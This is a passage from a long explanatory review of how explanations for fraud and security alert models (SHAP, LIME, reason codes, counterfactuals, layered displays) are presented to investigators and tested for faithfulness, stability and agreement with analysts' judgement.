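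Adding up shares was safe for that model, a linear regression, but it isn't safe for every model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the Shapley value of a group of features need not equal the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model adds 0.60 only when the device, the browser and the country are all new. Each feature gets 0.20, so adding the device and browser gives 0.40, twice the country's share. If the software treats the device and browser as one item from the start, that item and the country get 0.30 each. An investigator would see the device and browser as the leading reason with the first method, but tied with the country with the second.

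Colours are confusing because tools use them differently. SHAP charts use red for features that raise the score, while ELI5, another explanation tool, uses green. In an ELI5 table for a fraud alert, the deepest green would mark the strongest reason for suspicion. The word "positive" is similarly confusing when it describes a contribution that is bad news for a child, so Zytek and colleagues wrote "risk factor" and "protective factor" instead of "positive" and "negative". Bar length can mislead too. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports that SHAP charts have long bars even when every contribution is small, so a reader who ignores the axis may mistake weak reasons for strong ones.

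Finally, a percentile depends on the comparison group. At the online merchant described earlier, the review band runs from about the 82nd to the 97th percentile of all payments. About 85% of the payments in that band are honest, even though "riskier than 90% of payments" sounds alarming.

### Reason codes

Short standard statements such as "Age value of 70 is high" are called reason codes, and the practice of giving them comes from American credit law. As *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) explains, a lender that turns down an applicant must disclose the principal reasons, but the law doesn't define "principal". The official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants, and reporting the largest shortfalls. In SHAP's terms, these groups are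 different backgrounds, and they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

Recent methods use Shapley values for the same purpose. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares a declined applicant with an accepted one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs a procedure of this kind from Wells Fargo researchers. The procedure favours the factors that account for the largest shares of the gap between the two applicants' scores. Shapley's rule doesn't specify which accepted applicant to use, so someone has to choose one.

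Fraud teams have borrowed the format for investigators, who want to know what to check rather than what to fix, as a declined applicant would. The sentence "Age value of 70 is high" omits how much the age added to the score, what counts as high and why it should matter. The advantage of such a sentence is that the software fills in a fixed template, so the same SHAP values always produce the same wording. A language model can write more freely, but it can also add its own errors.

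### Bar charts and their alternatives

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six displays in an online study of 438 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person used one display to answer questions about a model's decisions on seven loan applications. All six displays used the same feature order and contribution values, so any differences would come from the presentation, not the explanation method.

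| Display | What the reader sees | Comprehension score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME chart | Bars on either side of a line, with the predicted probabilities and a table of values | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Bars that lead step by step from a base value to the prediction | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | A single bar, with features pushing the prediction from opposite sides | 38.7 | 45.8 |
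| ELI5 table | Features and their contributions in coloured rows | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A small graph for each feature of how the prediction would change with it | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule under which the model consistently makes the same prediction | 23.0 | 53.9 |

Participants scored much higher on comprehension with the four displays that state each feature's contribution. This is partly because the questions asked what the model would decide, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards yes or no, and a bar chart shows those answers almost directly. The ceteris-paribus graphs might have produced the best scores if the questions had asked what would happen to an applicant who worked ten more hours a week. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding, with a correlation of only 0.33 between their self-rated understanding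 and their scores.

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The model favoured men, and readers of the clearer displays were more likely to notice, so their lower trust was reasonable. A fraud team that chooses the display its analysts say they trust most could therefore pick one that hides the model's faults.

Bars also don't show the order of events, which matters in network security. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) uses a detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph, with programs and files as points and events as the links between them. The researchers' software highlights the links that contributed most to an alert, such as a web server starting a command shell. An analyst could follow the attack from one link to the next, although the researchers have yet to build the dashboard for this. They found that a standard method could highlight different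 links after small changes in its starting conditions, and they adapted another method to estimate the uncertainty. Their software leaves those estimates out of its final report, so an analyst would not see how uncertain the explanation is.

### Showing similar past cases

An investigator may care less about why the model flagged a payment than about how often such flags have been right. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a display designed to show how often they were right.

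The software computes the new alert's SHAP values and searches a store of past cases with known outcomes for those with the most similar values. The analyst chooses how many to retrieve. The software then plots the alert and the retrieved cases on a chart where similar cases lie close together, and colours each retrieved case by its true outcome. If most of the cases nearest the new alert were false alarms, the analyst has reason to doubt the alert.

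Weerts and colleagues match on SHAP values because the model may treat similar-looking payments differently. If a decision tree first splits on whether the amount exceeds $10,000, payments of $9,990 and $10,010 go down different branches even if they are otherwise identical. The model's record on one is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on the other.

The researchers first tested the idea on simulated analysts. They assumed that an analyst's confidence in an alert would equal the share of its neighbours that were true cases, with each neighbour weighted by one divided by its distance so that closer ones counted for more. For an alert with one fraud at distance 1 and two honest payments at distance 2, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a confidence of 50%. Without the weighting, it would be 33%.

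They then checked whether this confidence ranked alerts better than the model's own score, using fraud data from a Dutch bank and three public datasets. On the fraud data and two of the public datasets, the simulated analyst mostly did better than the model, averaged over settings from 1 to 500 neighbours. It did worse on the third public dataset, which concerns income. Matching on SHAP values beat matching on raw features in every dataset except one about customers leaving a company. The fraud data typically required at least 20 neighbours, so showing an analyst only the most similar case would probably not be enough.

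This shows that the neighbours contain useful information, but not that people would use it well. The simulated analyst is a formula that a bank could use to re-rank the queue without showing anyone a chart. The only evidence from people is a usability test with four analysts at Rabobank, who gave the dashboard average ratings of 5.64 and 5.96 out of 7 on a survey of usefulness and ease of use. Weerts and colleagues did not measure whether the analysts' decisions improved.

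The display also depends on reliable outcomes, so Weerts and colleagues recommend a separate colour for unverified cases, which are common in money laundering. A bank that coloured the points by earlier investigators' verdicts would show analysts their colleagues' opinions as if they were facts. The child-welfare screeners in the Sibyl project had a similar worry, saying that their profession discourages basing decisions on apparently similar past cases because doing so can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers dropped the idea of showing similar cases in the screeners' decision tool, although county officials thought it could help them review unusual predictions afterwards.

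### Showing what would change the score

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a case that would change the result. For example, it might tell an analyst that the alert would not need review if the device were familiar. The analyst then knows how much checking the device could matter, which a SHAP bar doesn't show. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) notes that money-laundering investigators already ask what would make a case clearly benign or clearly suspicious.

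There are usually many possible changes, and the software has to pick a few. Developers often choose the one closest to the original case, but Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* that standard measures of closeness can miss what users prefer. In their study of 41 people facing credit scenarios, a measure adapted to each person's preferences predicted the favoured explanation 84% of the time. The participants were judging how hard each change would be to make, but an investigator isn't trying to help a suspect get a lower score and would probably prefer a change that is easy to check.

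Readers can also assume that a change that lowers the score would lower the actual risk. The Sibyl prototype had a "sandbox" where screeners could alter up to four facts about a case and see the new score. Screeners had asked for what-if answers, but worried that people would read them as advice about how to make a child safer, which the model could not provide. One participant didn't know whether changing one fact would automatically update related ones. Experts found the sandbox helpful in 16.4% of case reviews, compared with 91.8% for the list of factors.

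### An experiment with layered displays

A layered display starts with very little and lets the investigator open more detail. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared a layered display with three simpler formats. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each display, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. An AI system recommended an answer for every alert.

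The confidence display had a probability bar and colours for severity. The text display had two or three sentences, which a language model wrote to a fixed structure. The counterfactual display described what would change the AI's assessment. For example, it might say that the alert would get a lower priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. Sometimes it also had sliders to test other values. The layered version, which Rajhans calls the hybrid, had a confidence bar with a button that revealed the written reasons.

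| Measure | Confidence | Text | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed initial answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid's lead over the confidence and text displays was statistically significant, but its lead over the counterfactual display was not. Each percentage is based on 96 decisions, so the gap between 82% and 78% is about four alerts. The hybrid did impose a significantly lower workload than the counterfactual display. Oddly, a confidence bar plus text did 11 points better than text alone. Rajhans attributes this to the layered design, but the experiment had no version with the same bar and text permanently visible, so the improvement may come from the bar instead.

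The confidence display is close to a score-only condition, so the 17-point gap between it and the hybrid display is one of the more encouraging results for explanations. It calls for caution, though, because the sample was small, half the participants were students, the alerts were simulated, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. The paper also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were correct. If they were nearly always correct, a display could raise accuracy just by making people more likely to agree with the AI, and would do harm whenever the AI was wrong.

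The trust figures can't settle this, because they come from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. Rajhans labels them "trust calibration", but trust is calibrated when people trust the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong, and a single average can't show that. Rajhans also calls the hybrid's 23% of changed answers "justified", although the definition counts any change made after reading the explanation, including a change from right to wrong.

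Layering has some independent support. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) reports a study in which 24 people could move freely between a causal graph and two written explanations. The participants generally took the overall structure from the graph and turned to the text when something was unclear. Zytek and colleagues adopted a simple form of layering after screeners complained about seeing more than 400 factors. Their final screen shows ten factors, with a button for the rest.

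### What investigators ask for

In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one security operations centre. The interviewees saw an alert from a hand-written detection rule and a similar one from a neural network. They saw the neural network's alert first without an explanation, then with explanations from SHAP and LIME. Each explanation was a table of three features. The top SHAP reason was "No next header for IPv6", a technical detail of how the network traffic was packaged.

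Some interviewees found this useful. One said that the tables listed features "I never would have thought of checking" and gave them a place to start. But as a group, they thought neither kind of alert was faster to analyze, and that the machine-learning alert demanded more skill. They also said its explanation did not give them enough to make a decision. The hand-written rule had a strong advantage here because anyone could read exactly what triggered it, which was more than 50 connection attempts from one address within a second.

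Many of the analysts Eriksson and Grov interviewed wanted to know more about the model than SHAP or LIME could show, although the researchers had expected to hide its workings from them. The analysts also thought the model's past performance was relevant. The child-welfare screeners, by contrast, never rated the page on the model's overall logic as helpful, and said it might suit training better than live decisions. This may be because security analysts are used to inspecting detection rules, while the screeners spend five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing risk factors against protective ones. The updated Sibyl screen can show these two kinds of factors in separate columns. Both studies are small, and each comes from a single workplace.

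Even in plain wording, not every factor made sense to the screeners. One objected that the tool listed two parents' missing birth dates as a strong protective factor. The model may have used the missing dates, in which case the explanation was faithful to the model but gave the screener nothing to act on. Because the cases used synthetic data, the study could not test whether the tool improved decisions. People without child-welfare experience relied heavily on the model in 46.4% of reviews, compared with 15.6% for the screeners.

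Many requests from security staff are for context about the alert. Eriksson and Grov's interviewees wanted to know which machines were internal, what the sensor could see, and how colleagues had handled the same kind of alert before. Participants in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) said they often cannot recognise a false positive without knowing a machine's role and whether the traffic is part of normal business. A SHAP list can't supply this context if the model never had it. Ndichu and colleagues list explanations that don't fit security concepts and poor integration into analysts' tools among the main barriers to adoption.

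Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, observed five junior analysts who thought aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts consulted context, such as the behaviour of the machine involved, in 97% of the investigations, but looked for evidence about the attack itself in only 58% and for related alerts in 48%. The researchers then built a panel with four tabs, covering the alert's relevance, related alerts, context and attack evidence. It fills in some answers automatically and prepares searches for others. In a follow-up with four other analysts and 36 investigations, those using the panel gathered more of the relevant information about serious alerts in fewer steps. The alerts came from hand-written rules, so the panel had no model to explain, but a team could add each SHAP reason under the tab where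 an analyst would look for it.

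## How can one check that the reasons are the model's own?

An investigator can find out whether a device is new, but not whether the new device raised the score. That takes an experiment on the model, so data scientists usually do it. They change the alert's features, or the model itself, and see what happens to the score and the list of reasons.

### Deleting features from the top down

If a list is faithful, replacing its top feature with an ordinary value should change the score a lot, and replacing the bottom one should hardly change it. A deletion curve records this. The software replaces the features one at a time, in the order of the list, and rescores the alert after each step. If s₀ is the original score, sₖ is the score after k replacements and d is the number of features, the area under the curve is:

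Deletion area = (1 ÷ d) × Σ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ) ÷ 2, with k running from 1 to d

A small area means that the score fell early, which supports the list. An insertion curve instead starts from a background case and restores the alert's values in the order of the list, so a large area is better.

This example uses the earlier model, Score = 0.05 + 0.10A + 0.15N + 0.40NC, and the alert with a high amount (A), a new device (N) and a new country (C). The background is an ordinary payment with none of these features.

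| Order of the list | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, C, A (SHAP's order) | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.392 |
| N, A, C | 0.70, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.192 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.292 |
| A, N, C | 0.70, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.342 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.275 |

SHAP's order has the best insertion area of all six orders, but not the best deletion area. A list with the country last does better on deletion, because the new country adds nothing once the device is familiar. A list with the country second does better on insertion, because the country adds 0.40 once the new device is restored. A researcher who reports only one of the curves therefore favors one way of treating features that work in combination.

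The curves use only the order of the features, while faithfulness correlation also uses the size of their shares. The software replaces random groups of features and measures how closely the sum of each group's shares tracks the fall in the score. In the example, the shares of the device and country add up to 0.55, and replacing both lowers the score by 0.55. Replacing the device alone lowers it by the same amount, although the device's share is only 0.35.

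All of these measures depend on the values used to replace features. A SHAP list computed against a background of averages has an advantage in any test that replaces features with averages, as in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a variant called Remove and Retrain, which trains the model again without the listed features. They object that people who need explanations often have no access to the model. A bank's own data scientists have access, but retraining gives them a different model from the one they want to check. If an unfamiliar time zone always accompanies a new country, the new model can do just as well without the country by using the time zone. The country would then look unimportant, however heavily the original model relied on it.

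### Small changes, random models and retraining

Two nearly identical payments with nearly identical scores should usually have similar reasons. A measure called max-sensitivity checks this by slightly altering an alert many times and recording the largest change in the explanation.

Software that printed "new device" for every alert would get a perfect result on this stability test. A faithful list of reasons can do badly if the model itself is unstable. For example, a decision tree may send two nearly identical payments down different branches.

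*SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a review of explanation methods in security, includes a test that would catch the software that always prints "new device". The tester replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers and explains the same case again. If the list of reasons hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. Some methods fail this test, according to the review. Passing it does not show that the reasons are right, since the list can change and be wrong both times.

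Retraining raises a harder problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Suppose two features carry much the same information, and the random seed decides which of them the model relies on. Any ranking that places one above the other and stays the same after retraining will be wrong about some of the models.

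In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. To fix this, they propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 trained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. That suits a report on what the data support, but less so an audit file, because only one of those models scored the alert. The theorem concerns rankings for a model as a whole, though retraining could reorder the reasons for a single alert in the same way.

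### Models with known workings

Researchers can also write a model themselves and check whether the explainer recovers what they put in, as Heuss and colleagues did with an invented ranking of job applicants. The result depends heavily on the model they choose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that most attribution methods give correct answers for linear models. A fraud team would therefore learn little from a linear test case about how the same method handles a model made of a thousand decision trees.

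Someone also has to decide which list of reasons is correct, and the model's formula doesn't always determine that. In the three-feature model, the formula gives the new country a share of 0.20, but it also shows that the score falls by 0.40 without it. Krishna and colleagues note that true importances are usually unavailable for a deployed model.

### When explainers disagree

Because they have no known correct explanation to check against, many data scientists run several explainers and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

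The researchers defined measures for these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position. The lists "new device, new country, high amount" and "new device, high amount, new country" have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of one third.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on several models and datasets. One dataset used seven features to describe 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in negatively correlated orders for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of seven features, and two random lists of five would share about 71% of their entries. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with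 20 features, which is closer to the number a fraud model uses.

In a further survey, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they did choose, they often chose KernelSHAP.

Bhusal and colleagues trained a neural network to detect anomalies in system logs and used seven attribution methods to explain one suspicious sequence of ten events. Three methods gave the most weight to the first event, the receipt of a block of data, while others counted it as evidence against an anomaly. A security expert with more than ten years' experience was surprised that any method ranked it first. The expert's reaction is evidence about how plausible the explanations are, but it can't show which methods were faithful to the model.

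LIME and SHAP can give different lists of reasons and both be correct, because they answer different questions. LIME estimates how the score changes around the alert, while SHAP divides the score's distance from a background among the features. Agreement is also weak evidence, because two methods can share an assumption and therefore an error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control how much explainers disagree by changing how the model is trained. Such a model may be more convenient to explain, but agreement between its explainers is no longer an independent check.

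### Why adding up to the score is not enough

SHAP's shares always add up to the gap between the alert's score and the background average. This constrains only their total, so it doesn't guarantee that each share is accurate. A list that assigned the whole 0.65 in the example to the customer's shoe size would add up just as well. Shapley's other axioms exclude that list, but even shares that satisfy all the axioms leave out a great deal about the model.

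Suppose a model uses only the amount of a payment. It scores a $900 payment at 0.70, and the background average is 0.05, so the amount's share is 0.65. The score might rise with every extra dollar, stay flat between $800 and $1,000, or peak at $900 and then fall, because fraudsters like to stay under a $1,000 limit. The share is 0.65 in all three cases. An analyst who took it to mean "the larger the payment, the greater the risk" would be right about only the first model.

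A share of zero can also mislead, because the feature may still affect the score. If the background scores averaged 0.70, the amount would get a share of zero, even if a slightly smaller payment would halve the score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this mistake by treating eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

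Their theorem generalises the problem. It covers any method that is complete, meaning that the shares add up as SHAP's do, and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a plain sum of separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. Suppose someone uses only a feature's attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a case, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls". The theorem shows that, in the worst case, no such procedure can beat guessing:

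Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rate of correct answers when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the rate when the second is true. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and always giving the same answer gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the case, then adjusts their behavior further away so that both have the same attribution.

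This requires a model flexible enough to make those adjustments, such as a neural network, and features that can take a continuous range of values. The result does not apply to linear models. It also does not strictly cover tree ensembles or yes-or-no features, although the $900 example works equally well with a tree.

Explanation methods can also fail on models that were not built by an adversary. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the five tabular datasets, LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better, probably because both questions concern small changes. No method did well on images.

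SHAP was never meant to answer those questions, but people use it that way because investigators naturally want to know what would happen if a reason turned out to be false. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Under their assumptions, a general check for whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features can take about 20,000 evaluations. An analyst usually has a much narrower question, such as how a familiar device would affect the score, and the software can answer it by changing that one field and scoring the payment again.

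### Large shares for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, criticize SHAP using logic rather than statistics. They look for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the model's decision. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these minimal explanations, and irrelevant otherwise.

The main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. The first feature is irrelevant in this case, because changing it cannot change the output while the other three stay at 0. Yet if every combination of values is equally likely in the background, the first feature has the largest Shapley value in magnitude, 0.17, while the three relevant features get −0.12 each.

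This happens because Shapley's rule also averages over cases in which the other features differ. Setting the first feature to 0 makes an output of 1 possible in some of those cases, so it raises the average. The share reflects something true about the model, but an investigator who checked that feature would learn nothing about this case.

Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature received a larger share than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature received the largest share. These percentages overstate how often individual cases are affected, because each function has 16 inputs and one bad input is enough for the function to count. The researchers recorded 105,184 misorderings across more than a million combinations of function and input, or about one for every ten combinations.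 *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no features, but leaves open how common they are.

The same line of research has since narrowed its criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the value function, v(S), that SHAP normally uses, not to Shapley's formula for dividing the credit. It proposes simple changes to the SHAP software and other value functions, which are at least as hard to compute. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also attributes the problem solely to the value function.

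How much this matters for alerts depends on what the list explains. The idea of a guaranteed decision fits a threshold, such as the one that sends a payment to review. In a ranked queue, a feature that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.70 can move the alert up many places, so it would be odd to call that feature irrelevant even if the alert would have been flagged anyway.

| Use of a SHAP list | Result that affects it | Better approach |
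|---|---|---|
| Recording how a score differs from a stated background | None of these | Keep the background with the list |
| Predicting how the score would change if a detail were different | Bilodeau and colleagues | Change the detail and score the alert again |
| Finding the facts that were enough to trigger a flag | Marques-Silva and Huang | Compute the minimal sets, or change the value function |
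| Naming a model's most important features when several are correlated | Caraker and colleagues | Average several trained models and report ties |
| Confirming one explainer's list with another's | Krishna and colleagues | Decide which quantity the reader needs and test for that |

### Network flows that cannot exist

Changing features one at a time is especially problematic for alerts, because some combinations of their feature values are impossible. TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data across a network, and only TCP uses control flags such as SYN, which is used to open a connection. An explainer that mixes values from different records can easily create a UDP flow with a SYN flag, and the model will score that flow even though no such flow exists.

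Suppose two models score flows as follows.

| Flow | Can it occur? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP with SYN | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TCP without SYN | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| UDP without SYN | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| UDP with SYN | No | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The models would behave identically on all real traffic. But when SHAP explains the TCP flow with SYN, using the UDP flow without SYN as the background, it divides the difference of 0.60 equally between the protocol and the flag for Model 1 and assigns all of it to the flag for Model 2. An analyst would therefore see different reasons from the two models. Because explanations can differ even when behavior on real traffic does not, someone could also build a model whose explanations hide what it uses.

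El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues call this problem domain blindness in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). They prove that if an explainer queries only flows that obey the stated rules, it gives identical explanations for two models that respond identically on those flows. Their rules cover permitted values, the order of statistics (a maximum cannot be below a minimum), flags that apply only to certain protocols, and fields calculated from other fields.

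They audited three kinds of model (a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees) on four public intrusion datasets. They compared standard and protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The last two are designed for neural networks. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference case to the alert, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the two cases. Protocol-aware LIME draws values from records with the same protocol and repairs any flow that still breaks a rule. For other explainers, the protocol-aware version sometimes differed only in using a more realistic background or reference case.

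Standard LIME seemed perfectly repeatable in six of its twelve combinations of model and dataset, since it listed the same top features on every run. With the protocol-aware version, the average overlap between runs in those six fell to 0.575, where 1 means identical lists. In the other six, the average overlap rose from 0.31 to 0.58. The protocol-aware version was moderately repeatable throughout. Standard LIME ranged from very poor to perfect, so a team that tested it on only one dataset could have concluded that its repeatability was either very poor or perfect.

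The audit also measured how well attributions correlated with the change in the model's output when the researchers replaced top features with their averages. For LIME, this correlation changed sign in five of the twelve combinations, including all four with the neural network. Replacing features with averages can itself create impossible flows, the problem the audit set out to remove, so these sign changes don't show that the protocol-aware lists are less faithful.

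Agreement between explainers was also low. For the same neural network on one dataset, LIME's and SHAP's rankings had a correlation of −0.14. The protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had correlations above 0.9 on three datasets, but they used the same network and rule for choosing a reference case, so their agreement is partly due to shared assumptions.

The audit shows that the choice of queries matters, but not how much of the difference comes from broken rules, because the researchers did not count how often the standard explainers created impossible flows. The audit also changed sampling and repair together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A flow can also satisfy every rule and still be extremely unlikely. The precautions increased the time for each SHAP explanation of the gradient-boosted trees from 0.1 milliseconds to about two seconds, or more than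 half an hour for a queue of 1,000 alerts.

### The same explainers on a university's alerts

In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025), Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues tested the same four explainers on alerts from the security operations centre at Tallinn University of Technology. A rule-based detector had produced the alerts over 60 days in early 2022, and people had labelled groups of them as important or irrelevant. From a balanced sample of 20,000 alerts, the researchers used 16,000 to train a neural network and 4,000 to test it. The network classified 3,985 of the test alerts correctly.

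They then explained 2,000 test cases and calculated the faithfulness correlation described earlier. The table shows their results beside those for the neural network in the audit. The two studies calculated their correlations differently, so only the order of the explainers can be compared across columns.

| Explainer | Audit, standard | Audit, protocol-aware | University alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
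| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 |

DeepLIFT ranks first by a wide margin on the university's alerts but third among the standard versions in the audit, where SHAP ranks first. Kalakoti and colleagues suggest that DeepLIFT may be the preferred method for alerts like theirs. That is reasonable for their own network, but another security team would have to repeat the test.

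The measures also conflict within the Tallinn study. Integrated Gradients had the worst faithfulness correlation but came second on monotonicity. This test, which is related to the insertion test, checks whether the model's output rises steadily as important features are restored. Integrated Gradients passed it in 74% of cases, compared with 78% for DeepLIFT, 64% for SHAP and 60% for LIME. DeepLIFT was the most stable under small changes, with a max-sensitivity of 0.0008, compared with 0.02 for SHAP and 0.36 for LIME. The study's "reliability" score compares each method's list with five features that the centre's analysts chose, so it measures agreement with the analysts' intuition, not faithfulness.

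### Models simple enough to read

These tests are necessary because the explanation is separate from the model. A team can avoid this separation by using a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, a scorecard that adds points for each feature, or an additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The reasons are then the calculation itself. Anyone who can read the three-feature formula can see that a new country matters only when the device is also new, which the SHAP list does not show. The security analysts interviewed by Eriksson and Grov valued their hand-written rule for much the same reason.

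The usual objection to using a simple model is accuracy. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often predict better, and Bhusal and colleagues say this is particularly true of raw data such as system logs. Logs have to be turned into meaningful features before anyone can understand a model built on them, and a neural network does much of that work itself. Payment data usually arrive as a table of named features, so the objection is weaker there.

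In a ranked queue, a loss of accuracy matters only if it changes which alerts people open. Suppose a team replaces the three-feature model with a purely additive one, fitted to equal numbers of all eight combinations of features. The new model can't represent the joint effect of device and country, so it spreads the 0.40 between them. As a result, it wrongly ranks a payment with only a new country above one with only a high amount. But the four riskiest combinations stay in the same order, so a team that never reaches the bottom of its queue would lose nothing.

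Readable models have problems too. Analysts can inspect a scorecard with 54 entries, but few would keep it all in mind. Retraining can also change the reasons for a ranking. Caraker and colleagues show that this problem is extreme for the lasso, a linear method often used to keep models short, because it can keep one of two correlated features and drop the other. Analysts can see which features the resulting model uses, but next month's version may use different ones. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes.

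A bank can measure how many more frauds it would miss with a readable model than with a complex one by training both on the same past alerts, then counting the confirmed frauds that each puts among the 50 alerts its investigators have time to open. If the counts are close, the readable model is the better choice because nobody has to test whether its reasons are its own.

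## How can one test whether the reasons match an investigator's?

A list of reasons can be faithful to the model and still differ completely from the reasons an investigator would give. To measure the difference, researchers ask investigators for their own reasons, put those reasons and the SHAP list on a common scale, and calculate how closely they agree. The result is the explanation's match with intuition, and a high match is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

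Calculating how closely the reasons match an investigator's is easy, but the result depends on how researchers collect the reasons and which measure they choose. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely investigators agree with one another.

### Asking before showing

Investigators should give their reasons before they see the explanation, because people who have just read a sensible explanation can easily believe they would have said the same. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and a SHAP-based explanation, and then said whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. They agreed 96.9% of the time, counting "somewhat agree" as agreement. They may have reasoned that way, or the explanation may have influenced their answers.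 The figure would be more informative if compared with the agreement rate for deliberately wrong explanations.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a security operations centre, reports a similar problem. The assistant's reasoning had influenced the analysts who used it, so the researchers did not treat them as independent judges of its accuracy.

*Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* describes a better procedure. Five physicians scored the relevance of 30 risk factors from 1 to 5 without seeing the model's ranking or knowing the purpose of the exercise. The researchers had drawn the factors from the top, middle and bottom of that ranking and shuffled them. A form that lists only the model's highest-ranked features shows reviewers which features those are, and it gives them no way to identify relevant features to which the model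 gave little or no weight.

Researchers also have to decide whether to show the model's score while they collect analysts' reasons. An analyst who knows that an alert scored 0.90 may look harder for reasons to find it suspicious. Hiding the score gives a cleaner record of the analyst's own view, although analysts normally see the score at work.

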